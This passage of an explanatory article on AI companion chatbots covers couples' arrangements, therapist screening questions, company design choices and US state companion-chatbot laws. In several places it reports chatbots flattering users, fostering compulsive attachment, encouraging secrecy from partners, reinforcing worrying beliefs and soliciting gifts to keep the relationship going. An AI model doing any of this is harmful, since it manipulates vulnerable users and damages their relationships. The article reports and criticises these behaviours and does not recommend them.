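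The last term, stopping on request, may be hardest to keep, even for someone who agrees to it sincerely. Most of Chen and Hiniker's participants who broke up with their AI companion went back. Companies can also change a companion without asking the couple. Fike describes Ayrin, a married woman who at one point spent dozens of hours a week talking to Leo, her ChatGPT boyfriend. After a software update made Leo even more agreeable, she lost trust in its advice and eventually stopped using it. She then began a relationship with a man she had met through the AI companion community, which an agreement about software would not have covered.

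Some couples think an open arrangement works. In a survey that Fike mentions, 67% of 1,000 people who identified as "AI-poly" believed their human relationships had improved since they introduced a chatbot. But people whose partner left over the chatbot are unlikely to call themselves AI-poly, so couples can't rely on the figure to predict how such an arrangement would go for them.

### Therapists

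It seems better for therapists to ask clients about chatbots routinely than to wait for them to bring it up, because many users have told nobody. A broad question, such as "Do you ever talk to an AI about personal things?", is easier to answer than "Do you have an AI girlfriend?" It also covers people who gradually started confiding in ChatGPT and would never call it a companion.

A man who hides his AI girlfriend from his wife will probably deny it if a couples therapist asks in front of her. If the therapist also sees each partner alone, she needs to explain beforehand how she will handle secrets, or she may end up keeping one from the other partner.

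The next step is to find out what the person uses the chatbot for. Willoughby and colleagues raise two concerns, compulsive use and avoidance of difficult conversations, which call for different responses. The questions in the table are based on their argument and on interviews with users. They can help start a conversation but are not a diagnostic test.

| Question | Suggests occasional use | Suggests compulsive use | Suggests avoidance |
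|---|---|---|---|
| When do you open it? | At odd moments, and skips it easily | When the urge comes, even during work or sleep | Mostly after an argument, or instead of one |
| What happens when you stop? | Not much | Repeated failed attempts, with distress | Fine until the next conflict |
| What do you do afterwards? | Gets on with the day | Regrets the lost time but soon returns | Feels better and drops the subject with the partner |

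Hours alone are a poor guide to how much control people have over their use. Someone who chats for two hours on a Sunday may have more control than someone who checks an app for five minutes, 30 times a day. Willoughby and colleagues cite early research suggesting that some users develop compulsive patterns of use.

A client who isn't sure could keep a diary for two weeks, noting what happened before each chat and whether they later raised the matter with their partner. If most chats follow a quarrel and the client rarely raises it afterwards, the couple should work on how they argue, since deleting the app wouldn't fix that. For compulsive use, a planned break makes more sense, with some preparation for the loneliness that several of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt when they stopped.

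The evidence doesn't justify telling every client to quit, since some interviewees thought a chatbot had helped them with their human relationships. The therapist in the Chinese interview study changed their advice as the client came to rely on the AI. That seems to be the right approach, because the best advice depends on what the chatbot is doing for the client at the time.

Fike reports that Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, has treated 12 hospitalised patients whose psychotic symptoms appeared to worsen through chatbot use. Sakata cautions that "AI psychosis" isn't an official diagnosis and that these patients had other vulnerabilities. Twelve cases can't show how common the problem is, but they are reason enough for therapists to ask whether a chatbot has encouraged beliefs that worry a client's family, and how it has responded to any talk of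 suicide.

### Companies

OpenAI has already built a version of ChatGPT that uses no romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings, but only for teenagers. The company began giving it in August to every user it can identify as under 18, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026).

Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the launch is an admission that OpenAI knowingly serves harmful features to adults and could switch them off. OpenAI evidently could switch them off, but the launch doesn't show that it considers them harmful to adults. A company can reasonably think that a flirtatious chatbot is bad for a 14-year-old boy and acceptable for a 28-year-old woman. For adults, OpenAI has restricted erotica more than affection and, according to A Crítica, has repeatedly postponed its proposed "adult mode".

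Willoughby and colleagues claim that developers design companions to nudge users towards "compulsive attachment and increased time usage". Their survey didn't examine any product, so it can't show this. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is much better evidence that design affects attachment. But attachment to the warm versions grew even as their advantage in engagement faded, which complicates the claim. A company that tracked only engagement could miss the growth in attachment, which matters more.

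Companies have milder options than removing romance altogether. California will soon require them to turn off long-term memory and push notifications by default for children, and they could let adults turn these features off too. A user loses very little by turning off notifications. Memory is a harder choice because it lets a companion ask how a job interview went, but it also preserves what the user has said about a husband or wife.

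Reminders that the user is talking to an AI are popular with lawmakers. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, a New York legislator named Bores says that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human anyway, and that a reminder interrupts the growing attachment. This is plausible, but it isn't evidence that reminders work. If people become attached despite knowing they are talking to an AI, telling them again may not do much.

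Companies could easily test the reminder by showing it to a random half of consenting adult users for three months, then comparing attachment, time spent, and how often people tried to cut down and failed. They could test a different message too, such as one suggesting that users discuss a quarrel with their partner. They could also publish an estimate of how many adults use their chatbots romantically, which would be more useful than another opt-in survey.

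Companies have less reason to publish results that could lead to tighter rules. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported California's latest chatbot law. But McQue (2026) found in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products. A company's support for a law is therefore weak evidence of how strict the law is.

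### Companion-chatbot laws

By September 2026, 12 US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists New York's, California's and Hawaii's as already in effect and the other nine as starting in 2027. All 12 require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Most also have a longer list of protections for minors.

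New York's law came first, in November 2025. New York State's *Section 1702* (2025) requires that users of any age be told they are not communicating with a human. This notice must appear at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours as it continues, though the opening notice is required only once a day. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

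California's SB 243 followed in January 2026 and gives adults less protection. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. Its three-hour reminders and limits on sexual content apply only to users the company knows are minors. California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 draft, describes three-hour notices for users in general and limits on emotionally manipulative ways of prolonging engagement, but neither made it into the final law. The final law kept adults' right to sue over violations that injure them, for at least $1,000 per violation.

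| Law | Starts | What applies to adults | What applies only to minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | November 2025 | AI notice at the start and every three hours; suicide and self-harm protocol | Nothing further |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | AI notice only if the chatbot could pass for human; suicide and self-harm protocol | AI notice in all cases; break reminders every three hours; limits on sexual content |
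| Washington HB 2225 | 2027 | AI notice every three hours; no claiming to be human; suicide and self-harm protocol | Hourly notices; no imitating a romantic partner |
| California SB 1119 | January 2027, with most duties from July | Age checks, unless everyone gets the children's version | Memory and notifications off by default; time limits; risk assessments and audits |
| New York, 2026 | January 2027 | Age checks before the chatbot can act as a companion | No simulated relationships, flattery, sexual content or encouragement of secrecy |

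These notices would barely affect Tom, who chats for 40 minutes a night. In New York, he would see one notice a day and never reach the three-hour reminder. In California, he would probably see none, because nobody would mistake his AI girlfriend for a human. Once the 2027 laws start, seven states will require three-hour notices for adults, going by the list in MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Someone like Ayrin might see several a day, but she never believed that Leo was human.

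The legal definitions also matter, because ChatGPT was the most common platform in the BYU survey. New York's General Business Law Section 1700 covers only systems that remember past sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could argue that this exempts ChatGPT, even when a user treats it as a romantic partner. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it probably includes some general chatbots, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), an analysis of SB 1119.

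The newest laws mainly affect adults through age checks. On 28 October, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law, which prohibits a dozen features for under-18s (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Under *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), a company cannot offer those features to anyone until it has established that the user is an adult. An adult who refuses the check could therefore lose features such as an AI companion saying it loves them.

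Age checks pose a particular risk for people who want to keep a companion private, since uploading a passport to a romance app creates another record that could leak. The New York law reduces this risk. Until the state issues detailed rules, companies must offer at least one method that either doesn't rely on government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and they must delete the information straight after the check.

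Congress has also concentrated on children. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act in April, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). The bill would ban under-18s from using AI companions. The House passed an online child safety package in June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that differences with Senate versions left its future unclear. Adults may gain more from existing consumer law. In October, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had harmed children and deceived adults.

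### Whether the law should do more for adults

Willoughby and colleagues call for educators, policymakers and the public to discuss AI companions, but they propose no particular law. They warn that without "any policy intervention" the platforms are likely here to stay. One of the authors, Michael Toscano, who formerly ran the Institute for Family Studies, has campaigned for child-safety laws on technology. The survey does little to support that campaign because it included nobody under 18.

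The researchers mainly recommend education, especially for young men. They think few young adults understand how companies design chatbots to create an emotional bond. This may be true, but they report no question that tested what respondents knew. Education still has an advantage over regulation because it leaves the decision to the user. A good lesson would explain how a chatbot's warmth can increase attachment and who can read users' conversations. It would avoid the claim that an AI girlfriend makes a stable relationship 46% less likely, because that claim gets both the arithmetic and the causation wrong.

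One argument against regulating private use is that adults are already free to write love letters to fictional characters, read erotica and fantasise about people other than their spouse. To enforce limits on what adults say to a chatbot, someone would have to inspect their intimate messages, which seems worse than most of the harms anyone has shown. A hurt partner has a real grievance, but can object, renegotiate or leave without the state's help. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, says that chatbot bills in many ways "seek to regulate loneliness".

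Chatbot laws are also hard to draft clearly. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told Levy that New York's new law leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If flattery is illegal, a company may not know whether its chatbot can praise a poem. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns of moral panic and a patchwork of state rules, and recommends transparency and targeted safeguards. Ambrose writes about children, but the argument applies even more to adults, who have a stronger claim to decide for themselves.

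These are good arguments against policing users but weaker ones against regulating companies. Tom is free to confide in a program, but the company that runs it may profit from his attachment and knows far more than he does about how the program works. Washington's law will stop chatbots from asking minors for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". Extending that rule to adults would restrict a sales tactic without restricting what anyone may say to an AI girlfriend.

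New York's ban on encouraging secrecy is the provision most relevant to the BYU findings, but it too protects only minors. A companion app there can still legally urge a married man to hide his use of it from his wife. Extending the ban to adults would put almost no burden on honest companies, but it might not achieve much. Willoughby and colleagues didn't report asking participants whether a chatbot had ever suggested secrecy, and most people who hide their chatbot use probably thought of doing so themselves.
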